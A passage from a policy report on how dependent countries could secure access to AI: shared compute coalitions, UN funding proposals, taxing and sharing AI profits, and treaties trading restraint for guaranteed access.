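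### Free riders, imported chips and bilateral deals

Some countries may let others pay for shared computing power and models. When bidding for the EU's AI gigafactories opened, 18 of the 27 member states had signed the purchasing agreement, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. The Netherlands, which is rich and home to the chip-equipment maker ASML, was among the nine that hadn't. The operators of a shared data centre can refuse computing time to countries that don't contribute, but anyone can download an open model. This is a reason to fund open models from a common budget rather than through voluntary contributions.

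García-Herrero and Dutta warn that once a member has enough computing power for itself, it may withhold it from the pool while still benefiting from the coalition's bargaining power. They recommend publishing common measures of each member's dependence and agreeing on the rules before building anything, but they don't claim that this is enough.

Reliance on imported chips weakens all these projects. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) notes that the chips remain American. According to CDE Almería, the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, but these letters can't override a US licence requirement. A coalition is most exposed to such a requirement before its chips have arrived.

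Washington could also split the coalition. Besides making the threats that Brookings warns of, it might offer individual countries deals that stop an alternative from forming, according to Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance. Qatar was promised 300,000 chips, half as many as all seven gigafactories combined would have at full size, without having to persuade any partners.

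A smaller group may be harder to split. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) argues for partnerships between countries with complementary strengths. One group of companies is already trying this within the EU's programme. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nokia, Nscale, Telia, Verda and Skeleton are bidding together for a Nordic-Baltic site.

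### CERN, Airbus and Intelsat

Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote on the governing council. Committees of scientists choose experiments on merit, and researchers from non-member countries can take part. As an international organisation, CERN also has legal immunities that protect it from the courts of its host countries.

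Spain left CERN in 1969, largely because of the cost, and returned in 1983. The United States never became a full member, but in 1997 it agreed to contribute $531 million to the Large Hadron Collider, which thousands of American physicists wanted to use. So a shared facility can survive departures and get outsiders to pay if its machines are good enough. But CERN's members don't compete much over its results, which everyone can read. Computing time is different, because one country's hospital can't use the hours that another country's tax office has taken.

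Airbus began in 1970 as a consortium of aircraft makers. García-Herrero and Dutta admire how it divided the work, with British wings, German fuselage sections and Spanish tails, though they say its success isn't typical. The British government had pulled out in 1969 because it doubted the project's prospects, but the company making the wings stayed in. The first Airbus flew with American engines, so an AI consortium that starts with imported chips won't necessarily fail.

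Airbus also shows how slow pooling between countries can be. It didn't deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003, and governments supported it with loans for decades. Dividing work by country caused expensive mistakes. In 2006, the wiring for the A380 didn't fit because German and French engineers were using incompatible design software. A frontier AI developer can tolerate such delays even less. It would do better to put its researchers in one place and spread the contracts for buildings, energy and applications among the member countries.

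Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, linked votes to each country's expected share of use. The American company Comsat started with 61% of the votes and managed the system. Under new rules in 1973, shares followed actual use, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. Comsat lost its management role by 1979. A coalition could similarly let a dominant supplier join on condition that its power shrinks on a fixed schedule.

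But voting reform didn't remove Europe's dependence on American rockets. When France and Germany needed to launch their own Symphonie satellites, the United States agreed only on the condition that the satellites wouldn't compete commercially with Intelsat. This helped persuade Europe to build the Ariane rocket. For an AI coalition, the equivalent dependence would be on chips.

### Ten states and 100,000 accelerators

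Suppose ten states build a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. Building it costs €5 billion, the upper end of EuroHPC JU's estimate, and another €1 billion should cover electricity, staff and repairs for five years. The states pay according to national income. Two large, rich states pay €1.8 billion each, three medium-sized ones pay €600 million each, and five populous, low-income states pay €120 million each. Each state also spends €80 million on fast connections and its own engineers.

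Assuming comparable chips rent for €2 an hour, five years of one accelerator is worth €87,600. A state leaves if its share of the cluster is worth less than it spends. "Need" means population, reduced for countries that already have their own computing power. Each percentage is a state's share of both votes and computing time, and the figure after it is the state's gain or loss over five years.

| Rule | Each large state | Each medium state | Each low-income state | Who leaves first |
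|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 10%, loses €1,004 million | 10%, gains €196 million | 10%, gains €676 million | Both large states |
| By payment | 30%, gains €748 million | 10%, gains €196 million | 2%, loses €25 million | All five low-income states |
| By need | 15%, loses €566 million | 5%, loses €242 million | 11%, gains €764 million | All large and medium states |

Equal shares would destroy the coalition, and so would sharing by need. Under equal shares, the two large states would leave and take 60% of the money with them, so the other eight could afford only 5,000 accelerators each. The medium states would then lose money and leave too. The five low-income states could afford only 2,000 each, too few to justify their connection costs, so they would also leave.

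Dividing computing power according to what each state pays is stable but excludes the states with the least computing power of their own. The two large states would also hold 60% of the votes and could decide everything by simple majority. If every state had an equal vote, the low-income states would pay 10% of the cost and need only one ally to outvote everyone else.

Dividing computing time by both payment and need solves most of this. If the members share out 80% of the time by payment and 20% by need, each large state gets 27,000 accelerators, each medium state 9,000 and each low-income state 3,800. They gain €485 million, €108 million and €133 million respectively, so all ten stay. They would all stay with any share for need between about 4% and 44%. To pass a decision, the coalition could require the support of six states that together pay at least 65% of the cost. The five richer states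 would then need at least one low-income partner, and neither large state could block a decision alone.

These gains depend on the price of renting. If it fell below about €1.55 an hour, the pool would cost the ten states more than its computing time was worth, and it would be justified only if the security of having their own machines were worth the difference. Chips improve quickly, so this could easily happen within five years. The members should therefore replace the chips in stages instead of buying all 100,000 at once.

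A member could also leave for a good bilateral deal. If the United States offered one large state the same computing time for €1.50 an hour, that state would save money by leaving. The other nine could still run a cluster of 70,000 accelerators and be better off under the mixed rule. Even if both large states left, the remaining eight would benefit from a cluster of 40,000, as long as the cost per chip didn't rise much. An exit rule like EuroHPC JU's, under which departing members still pay for what they have already approved, would give the remaining members time to scale down their plans.

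## Paying for capacity and sharing AI's income

Even the low-income states in that example each had to find €200 million, more than the poorest countries could spare. Donors could pay for the computing power, training and data these countries need to use AI, or poor countries could receive a share of the profits that AI companies earn elsewhere. Aid for basic capacity would cost a few billion dollars. Profit-sharing could bring in far more if AI becomes as lucrative as investors hope, but companies or their home governments would have to give up money they currently have no duty to share.

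### The UN's minimum

In 2024, the UN's member states asked Secretary-General António Guterres to find ways of paying for AI capacity in developing countries. Their request, set out in *Objective 5.9*, covered only voluntary financing and emphasised money from companies and philanthropists. Guterres replied in July 2025 with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966).

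Guterres sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have unreliable electricity and internet connections, very few AI specialists and usually no national AI strategy. Tier 1 countries have some computing power in universities or government institutes and are trying out AI in areas such as health and farming. Kenya, which has a strategy and several pilot projects, probably belongs in tier 1 or above. Tier 4 countries train their own large models.

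To leave tier 0, a country needs what Guterres calls a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". This consists of skilled people, computing power, data, models that local engineers can adapt, a national strategy and cooperation with other countries. With these, a government should be able to test AI in public services, write informed laws and help negotiate technical standards. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, compared with 59% of all UN members.

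Guterres expects the minimum to be about the same size in every country at first. This makes planning easier, but it is hard to believe that the same minimum would suit both Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, and Ethiopia, with more than 130 million. The UN has also not worked out what the minimum would cost. Its figure of $1 billion to $3 billion is an initial commitment that would move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years.

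Several proposals for raising this money come from global health. Technology companies could donate 0.01 to 0.05% of the value of their transactions. Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had combined sales of about $2 trillion in 2025, so if all their sales counted, they would give between $200 million and $1 billion a year. Guterres compares this to a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. But France and some other countries legally require passengers to pay that charge, while technology companies could decline to donate.

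Governments could also promise money over 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank could sell bonds against those promises to make the money available at once. In their first five years, similar bonds nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, an alliance that vaccinates children in poor countries. A vaccination can protect a child for decades, but AI chips would be obsolete long before the donors finished paying for them, so bonds would be better suited to buildings and power lines.

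In a third scheme, a creditor cancels a country's debt if the country spends the same amount on AI. This frees up money only if the country would otherwise have repaid the debt. If it would have defaulted, the deal commits it to new spending.

Whatever the source of the money, donors could pay it out in stages as countries achieve agreed results. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria works this way and has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. AI capacity is harder to measure than the number of patients a clinic treats. Publishing a national strategy is the easiest milestone, but it may change nothing. Donors would learn more by checking whether a ministry's own staff can run and repair an AI service.

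### The Global Fund for AI since February 2026

In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres called for a Global Fund for AI (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). The target was $3 billion, which is the top of the range in A/79/966 and, by his description, less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. In July, he promised to send recommendations for the fund to the General Assembly "shortly" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*), and later that month UN News (2026) reported that they would come soon.

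The fund was still a proposal in late November, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), and no government or company appears to have pledged money. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the next Secretary-General will have to decide whether to keep asking for it. Participants at a November summit in Barbados called for more investment in poor countries' AI capacity. They also proposed shared regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

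The United States is an unlikely donor. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warning in September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." A fund for training and chips wouldn't govern anyone, but the US government already helps its companies sell AI abroad, so it may see little reason to pay for a neutral alternative.

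The UN has made more progress with a network of training centres, which needs less money to start. Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026, in Chinese) describes the network's founding in Geneva on 5 July 2026, with members from 19 countries and organisations. Centres from Brazil, China, Germany, India, Kenya and Senegal were among the signatories. They plan to write shared courses and widen access to open computing and data.

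A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai led the network's temporary secretariat and the drafting of its rules, and also trains officials from the Global South. Fudan's list of signatories includes neither the United States nor Britain. If they stay out, China will have more say over what officials in poor countries learn about AI, and perhaps over which models they practise on.

### What $3 billion could buy

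The fund's $3 billion could buy one cluster of 100,000 AI chips, at the low end of Woodward and Rogoyski's cost estimate, or about 8% of a one-gigawatt data centre. Anthropic now spends that much on compute in about four weeks. Guterres put private investment in AI infrastructure in 2025 at nearly half a trillion dollars, so the fund equals about two days of that investment.

A single large cluster would therefore be a poor purchase, because it would use up the whole budget and need roughly as much electricity as all of Lesotho uses at its peak. The fund could do more with the same money by paying to run existing models, train people and collect data.

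The UN classes 92 member states as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small island countries. Dividing $3 billion equally would give each about $33 million. The budget below instead pays for a shared pool of chips and divides most of the remaining money equally. It uses the salaries, chip prices and model costs from the $200 million national plan.

| Item | Cost over four years | What it buys |
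|---|---|---|
| Shared inference | $1.2 billion | About 4,000 chips at regional sites, with buildings, power and staff |
| Skills | $920 million | 50 specialists in each country |
| Data | $460 million | $5 million per country for public records and material in local languages |
| Adapted models | $276 million | One model per country |
| Testing and administration | $144 million | Independent evaluation, audits and the fund's own staff |

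If each chip produced 100 to 300 tokens a second, the regional sites could serve 144,000 to 432,000 officials asking 20 questions a day, with room for busy periods. That is roughly 1,600 to 4,700 officials per country. At the rate Lambda measured on its small system, the sites could serve only about 27,000 officials in total. The fund should also try to negotiate a lower price. Large clusters cost $50,000 per chip, and at that price the same money would buy nearly five times as many chips.

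Data may be a better investment than chips. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the UN's scientific panel on AI found that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some of them. Native speakers can write test questions that reveal these failures before a clinic relies on a model. The panel also found documented benefits from AI designed for particular tasks in health and farming. Such systems can often run on far less computing power than a general assistant.

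The fund couldn't solve the more basic problem of electricity and internet access. $3 billion is about 75 cents for each of the nearly four billion people who lack the basics needed to use AI. After four years, each government in this budget would also have to pay $2.5 million a year to keep its specialists.

### Who is in control when the funding ends

| Form of help | Control while the money lasts | Control afterwards |
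|---|---|---|
| Computing credits | The company sets the terms and usually chooses the models | The company can charge full price or end the service |
| Grants | Donor and recipient agree on what to buy | The recipient keeps any equipment and skills, but may lose its staff |
| Concessional loans | The government chooses within the lender's rules | The government keeps the equipment and the debt |
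| Owned infrastructure | The government runs the machines | The government stays in control while it can maintain them |

Computing credits are vouchers for a company's cloud or models. They are the fastest form of help because a university can start work the same day, but they leave the country with the least control. When the credits run out, researchers can keep any models and data they have copied to their own machines, but a hospital that built its booking system around the company's service has to pay for the service or rebuild the system.

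Concessional loans charge little or no interest, and development banks may give poor countries 30 years or more to repay them. If chips last five years, a government could replace a cluster five times before it finished paying for the original. These loans are better suited to fibre-optic cables and power stations, which other parts of the economy can also use.

A government has the most control when it owns its infrastructure, whether it pays with a grant, a loan or its own taxes. But even a donated 64-chip cluster, worth about $15 million, would need roughly $2 million a year for electricity, repairs and a small team. If the government can't pay, the machines will stand idle. Donors could pay part of the running costs for ten years, reducing their share each year, to give the government time to find the money.

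Guterres suggests that the least prepared countries combine a small amount of local computing power with foreign cloud services. This is probably the cheapest way to start, but suppliers could still withdraw the cloud services. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), written for the G7 group of rich democracies, recommends binding access rights and clauses that keep services running. A small country has little chance of getting such terms from a large cloud company on its own, but a fund that bought for dozens of countries could make these terms a condition of the contract.

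### Donated access and future customers

Much of the help on offer comes from companies and countries that sell AI. In November 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced $1 billion for AI projects in Africa. In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation promised $50 million in money, technology and support to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics, starting in Rwanda. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme, which have less commercial interest in AI, began carrying out their own joint programme in five countries in October 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*).

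Guterres proposes that the UN match countries with companies that offer services at cost or below the market price "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools." The obvious objection is that cheap or free access creates paying customers. Suppose a company gives 100 hospitals $100,000 of credits each. If providing the service costs 40% of the list price, the company spends $4 million. If 30 hospitals then stay and pay the full price, the company earns $1.8 million a year after costs and recovers the $4 million in a little over two years.

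The hospitals may still have gained, since 70 had a free year and the other 30 may have stayed because the service was good. The arrangement harms hospitals that stay only because leaving has become too expensive. A health ministry can reduce that risk by fixing the later price before the free period begins and keeping its own copy of all records. It can also ask for cash or for credits that work with several suppliers. A company that refuses all of these terms probably cares more about later sales than about the hospitals.

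Suppliers can also influence what a government plans to buy. Tech Policy Press' *UN reaches consensus on AI now comes the hard part* warns that a global fund or a scheme for donated services needs protection against conflicts of interest. It also warns that the UN's digital office relies heavily on voluntary funding.

In September 2026, that office launched a tool for writing national AI strategies. It was first used in Lesotho, where the government began by asking how to get computing power with limited energy and water. *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*, from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, lists G42's marketing chief on the launch panel and a Microsoft data-centre director as its moderator. Both companies know a lot about data centres, but they could also sell Lesotho the computing power it needs, so its officials should get a second opinion from engineers who have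 nothing to sell.

### Why rich countries paid to protect the ozone layer

The best precedent for compulsory contributions is the Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. Governments agreed in 1990 to create the fund, which helps poorer countries replace these chemicals. Rich countries pay into it according to the UN's scale of assessments, which is based largely on national income. Governments set its budget for 2024 to 2026 at $965 million.

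Donors accepted this mainly because they needed the recipients to join. China and India were about to produce millions of refrigerators, which could have undone much of the benefit of rich countries' cuts if they had used the old chemicals. Both governments refused to join without financial help. The initial three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992.

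The fund's rules also limited what donors could lose. The fund pays only "agreed incremental costs", such as the extra expense of converting a refrigerator factory, and recipients pay for anything they would have bought anyway. Seven donor countries and seven recipients sit on its executive committee, and neither group can outvote the other. Chemical companies in rich countries also expected to sell the substitutes. Even so, the United States opposed a new fund until shortly before the deal, and under the final text, the arrangement sets no precedent for other environmental problems.

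The same method could raise enough for AI. A $3 billion fund spread over four years needs $750 million a year. On the current UN scale, the United States would pay about $165 million of that, China $150 million and Britain $30 million. If the United States refused, the other countries could still provide about $585 million a year.

But rich countries have less reason to pay this time. Chemicals from refrigerators made in India could contribute to skin cancer in Texas, while hardly anyone in Texas suffers if Lesotho has no AI. Donors have a stronger reason to help with shared dangers. Criminals can use badly defended computers in one country to attack hospitals in another, so an AI fund could pay the incremental cost of finding and repairing security flaws. The United States also wants other countries to check who rents advanced chips in their data centres. Those countries could reasonably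 ask it to pay for the inspectors and, as part of the same deal, for some computing power.

### Taxing AI income abroad

A country can tax foreign AI companies on what they sell to its residents, even if they have no office there. Kenya already does this for digital services. It treats 10% of a foreign company's sales in the country as profit and taxes that at 30%, which comes to 3% of sales.

A tax on sales also reaches companies that make no profit, which still include many AI developers. But a supplier with few rivals can pass the tax on to Kenyan customers by raising its prices. Kenya can enforce the tax against companies that want to keep doing business there, and if a company refused to pay, it could order local banks and payment companies to withhold the money. Pressure from the supplier state is harder to resist. Canada cancelled its 3% digital services tax in June 2025 after President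 Trump broke off trade talks over it.

Governments had negotiated a more orderly system through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The system would apply to companies with sales above €20 billion and profits above 10% of sales. Countries where their customers live could tax a quarter of the profit above that 10%. Suppose an AI company makes a $30 billion profit on worldwide sales of $100 billion. Its profit above the 10% threshold is $20 billion, so these countries could tax $5 billion of it between them. If Kenya accounted for 0.1% of sales, it could tax $5 million of profit and collect $1.5 million at its 30% rate, half as much as under its own law.

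The OECD plan never took effect because it needed American ratification, and President Trump rejected it in January 2025. Governments are now negotiating a UN tax convention, with separate rules for cross-border services, and aim to finish it in 2027. The United States has also left those talks. Even a treaty that worked perfectly would bring little money to the poorest countries, because taxes based on sales go to the countries where the paying customers are.

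A global minimum corporate tax does even less for them. Many countries now make large companies pay at least 15% tax on their profits, but the country where a company reports its profits usually has first claim to the money. If an AI developer sells to customers in Kenya and reports the profit in Ireland, Ireland collects the tax. In January 2026, governments also agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the main rules that would let other countries top up those groups' taxes to the minimum. The minimum can still discourage companies from shifting profits to tax havens, but this mainly benefits countries where AI companies have offices and staff.

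### Owning part of the companies

A government can also buy shares in AI companies. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed companies on average, so Norwegians already receive a small part of AI's profits. The Emirati investment company MGX has invested in OpenAI. Shares pay off most if AI companies capture a large part of the world's income, which is when countries without such companies would need the money most. Buying shares also requires no new treaty, because company law already entitles shareholders to their dividends.

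Poor countries have little money to invest, and AI shares could lose much of their value. Donors could reduce these countries' risk by putting shares into a trust that pays them the dividends. A trust with $10 billion of shares yielding 1% a year would distribute $100 million annually without selling any. Such a small stake wouldn't give the beneficiaries any control over access to AI. The supplier state could also freeze the shares, as Western governments froze much of Russia's foreign reserves in 2022.

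### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extreme profits. The promise costs little when a company makes it, because profits that large are unlikely. In return, the company may gain goodwill from governments and the researchers it wants to hire. A company already making such profits would give up much more by signing.

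The amount a company gives depends on its profit relative to world output, about $120 trillion a year. Suppose a company gives nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% on profits between 1% and 10%. The first two thresholds are then $120 billion and $1.2 trillion.

| Annual profit | Amount given at 1% | Amount given at 20% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
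| $100 billion | None | None | None |
| $600 billion | $4.8 billion | None | $4.8 billion |
| $2 trillion | $10.8 billion | $160 billion | $170.8 billion |

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025 and would have owed $120 million. A company with a $2 trillion profit would owe enough every year to pay for the proposed Global Fund 57 times over, or to give everyone on Earth about $21.

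A court could enforce the clause as a contract if the clause named someone with the right to sue, such as a trust for poor countries. The court would probably be in the United States, where most of the likely signatories are based. Shareholders might object that managers had given away their money, so they should approve the clause before it takes effect. The contract would also have to cover subsidiaries and any company that bought the business, because profits could otherwise move to them. Even then, a company earning $2 trillion a year would have enormous political influence, and its home government could tax the profits first or block payments abroad.

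OpenAI has already changed a similar promise. In 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and said anything above the cap would go to its non-profit parent. When the company restructured in October 2025, it removed the caps and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26%. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions before allowing the change, but foreign governments had no formal say. A trust for poor countries would be safer if it received shares at the start, because the company couldn't cancel them without the trust's consent.

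## International treaties and a say in the rules

Foreign governments had no formal say when OpenAI rewrote its promise about profits, or when the United States cut off Anthropic's customers. They could seek influence over the rules that AI companies and supplier states follow, or negotiate a treaty under which dependent states limit what they build and supplier states guarantee them access in return. Since 2025, governments have created several forums that offer some influence. No treaty trading restraint for access appears to be under negotiation, but older treaties on nuclear technology and seabed mining attempted similar trades.

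### The UN's panel and Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual meeting on AI. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer. The panel publishes one main report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

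In February 2026, the UN General Assembly approved the members of a 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence by a large majority, over strong American objections (LexisNexis, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The panel wrote its preliminary report in three months. According to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the panel thinks the AI divide comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as from unequal access. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

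The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every UN member state and lasts up to two days a year. Delegations from 163 countries came to the first session in Geneva in July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Dialogue can't adopt rules. Its main output is a summary by its two co-chairs, and UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw views converging: AI could greatly help development; gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries benefit; AI must respect human rights; and nobody can govern it alone. Agreeing on these points doesn't prevent a supplier state from cutting off a customer.

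The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, could produce more. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold talks in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on technology, during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly can also decide then whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. These talks are therefore the best opportunity for dependent states to add a sentence about advance notice of cut-offs to a UN text.

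But the resolution excludes military AI. American officials justified the June 2026 shutdown by citing the risk from foreign military intelligence, so they could argue that such orders fall outside the Dialogue's scope. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the UN process can't counter the technological dominance of the United States and China, though it can strengthen other countries' collective position.

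### What governments say they want

Developing countries mainly want help to build and govern AI themselves. The *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which Uruguay delivered in Geneva for more than 130 countries, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The group asked for permanent support for institutions and universities, technology transfer, and money, though only through voluntary schemes. It also wanted "policy space", the freedom for its members to set their own rules. It did not ask suppliers to promise continued service.

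The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, warns in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that poor countries risk entrenching their reliance on foreign AI, including systems trained on those countries' own data. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Geneva session, says in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) that developing countries fear they may never catch up.

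China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". That right would protect a country from American pressure to drop Chinese models, and it also suits Chinese exporters. It would not help if the Chinese government stopped the exports.

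The United States wants each country to make its own AI rules. In September 2026, at a US-hosted meeting in North Carolina, ministers from the G20 group of large economies adopted *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which call on members to "preserve national sovereignty" while allowing for international discussions. White House adviser Kratsios had said in New Delhi that February that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. The American approach lets Kenya regulate AI within its borders but leaves the United States to decide whether Kenya gets American AI.

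Governments in Geneva also disagreed about human rights. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, notes that the European Union and Australia referred explicitly to international human rights law, while the Group of 77 and Japan didn't mention human rights. Uruguay mentioned them in its own statement but not in the one it read for the Group of 77. According to the post, access to AI is the only recurring theme that could lead to commitments.

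### New Delhi, Shanghai and Manchester

About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration after the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026. The declaration came with a voluntary charter on spreading access to basic AI resources. Several leading developers separately promised to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. The tests could help a clinic judge whether a model works in Swahili, but nobody promised to keep the model available.

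China is building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, with headquarters in Shanghai (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Brunei, Iran, Togo, Vietnam and others signed later (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November, when China ratified the agreement, its foreign ministry counted 38 founding members (Mchunu, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

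The chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) says that WAICO will help countries in the Global South develop, use and govern AI. According to Tanner and colleagues, attendees at a Brookings forum in July were doubtful, and some said WAICO was more about optics than clear commitments. They also saw few African participants, but AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African countries among the first 29. The African members could ask China to promise in writing that it won't restrict Chinese models they already use.

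Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he hopes to agree while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes four guardrails. People must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and AI must serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

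None of the four concerns access. Britain is a dependent state, so it could reasonably ask for the same text to require notice before a cut-off. Kenya isn't a G20 member, so it would have to rely on the African Union to speak for it.

| Initiative | Position in December 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Preliminary report, with annual reports to follow | No government or company |
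| UN Global Dialogue | One session so far, another in May 2027 | Nobody |
| New Delhi declaration | About 90 endorsements | Nobody |
| WAICO | Ratification by China, signatures from other founding members | States that ratify, once the agreement takes effect |
| Manchester Compact | A proposal without an agreed text | Nobody |

WAICO's agreement is the only treaty here, and it probably binds members mainly on how they run the organisation.

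### Restraint in return for access

A treaty could go further if dependent states offered something that supplier states wanted. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that countries regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop outsiders from undercutting the arrangement. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, Mallaby and McGuire raise the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a possible model for AI safety talks two or three years from now.

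The parties would start by agreeing on which AI systems to control. They could choose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold in the abandoned Diffusion rule, and any smaller model that can carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. Dependent states would then declare their large data centres, admit inspectors and test powerful models before releasing them. They would also give up a short list of systems, such as models built for hacking.

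An international inspectorate would certify each country every year. Companies in the supplier states would have to serve certified countries on the same terms as customers at home, and could stop only by following a fixed procedure. Certified countries would also get a share of computing power or of AI companies' income. In return for other countries' restraint, supplier states would put their own developers through the same tests and report serious incidents to every party.

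Supplier states may see little reason to agree to a treaty, because most dependent states have almost nothing to give up. Kenya, for example, can't train a frontier model. Restraint by Britain, Japan, South Korea or the Emirates is worth more, but falling costs will gradually make every country's cooperation valuable. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls 4.5-fold a year, a model that costs $500 million to train now will cost about $1.2 million in four years. Dozens of governments and many companies could then build today's most dangerous systems, and supplier states would need help to stop them, much as rich countries needed India's and China's help to protect the ozone layer. Open-weight models could weaken this argument by spreading the same abilities sooner, leaving less for a treaty to control.

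A developer can switch off a model within hours, while a country that has disbanded its research teams needs years to rebuild them. Dependent states should therefore keep their researchers and fallback capacity under any treaty. Suppliers should also make the first concession, such as storing copies of their models' weights in a neutral country.

### What inspectors could check

Inspectors could find a large training run fairly easily today. The number of chips it needs is

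$$N = \frac{X}{f\,u\,T\,a^{t}}$$

where $X$ is the number of operations needed today, $f$ is a chip's top speed, $u$ is the share of that speed it achieves, and $T$ is the length of the run in seconds. Better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same capability by a factor $a$ each year, and $t$ is the number of years from now.

A run of $10^{26}$ operations would take about 29,000 Nvidia H100s working at 40% of their top speed for 100 days. At Woodward and Rogoyski's 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip, the site would draw 38 to 53 megawatts. Electricity records, satellite images and customs data would probably reveal it.

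If the hardware needed for the same capability fell by two-thirds each year, after three years it would take about 1,100 chips and two megawatts or less. A government could hide that in an ordinary building. The treaty would have to lower its threshold repeatedly, and inspectors would have to visit many more sites. They would have almost no chance of finding a small team that alters a downloaded model.

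| Promise | Who makes it | How to check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No secret training of large models | Both sides | Power use, chip records, visits | Small sites and rented foreign computers |
| No release of dangerous models | Both sides | Independent tests | Tests can miss abilities |
| Uninterrupted access | Supplier states | Customers' own records and regular test questions | Proof comes after the damage |
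| A share of income | Supplier states | Audited accounts and payments | Companies can move profits |
| Limits on internal and military AI | Supplier states | Inspectors inside companies and agencies | Official secrecy |

The promises that matter most to dependent states, such as continued access to AI, are easy to check but hard to enforce. Hospital staff would notice immediately if their AI stopped working, but inspectors couldn't turn it back on. Limits that supplier states place on themselves are harder to check. METR's review of Anthropic shows that a company can let outsiders examine its most sensitive work, though with heavy redactions. A foreign inspector would probably see less than METR did, and even less at a military laboratory.

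Supplier states can enforce restraint more simply, by cutting off access. McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, notes that the United States could shut off Chinese AI training on American clouds if it knew where it was happening. Moving everyone's computing onto American clouds would make a treaty easy to police, but it would also increase the dependence that the treaty was meant to reduce.

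### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty delivered

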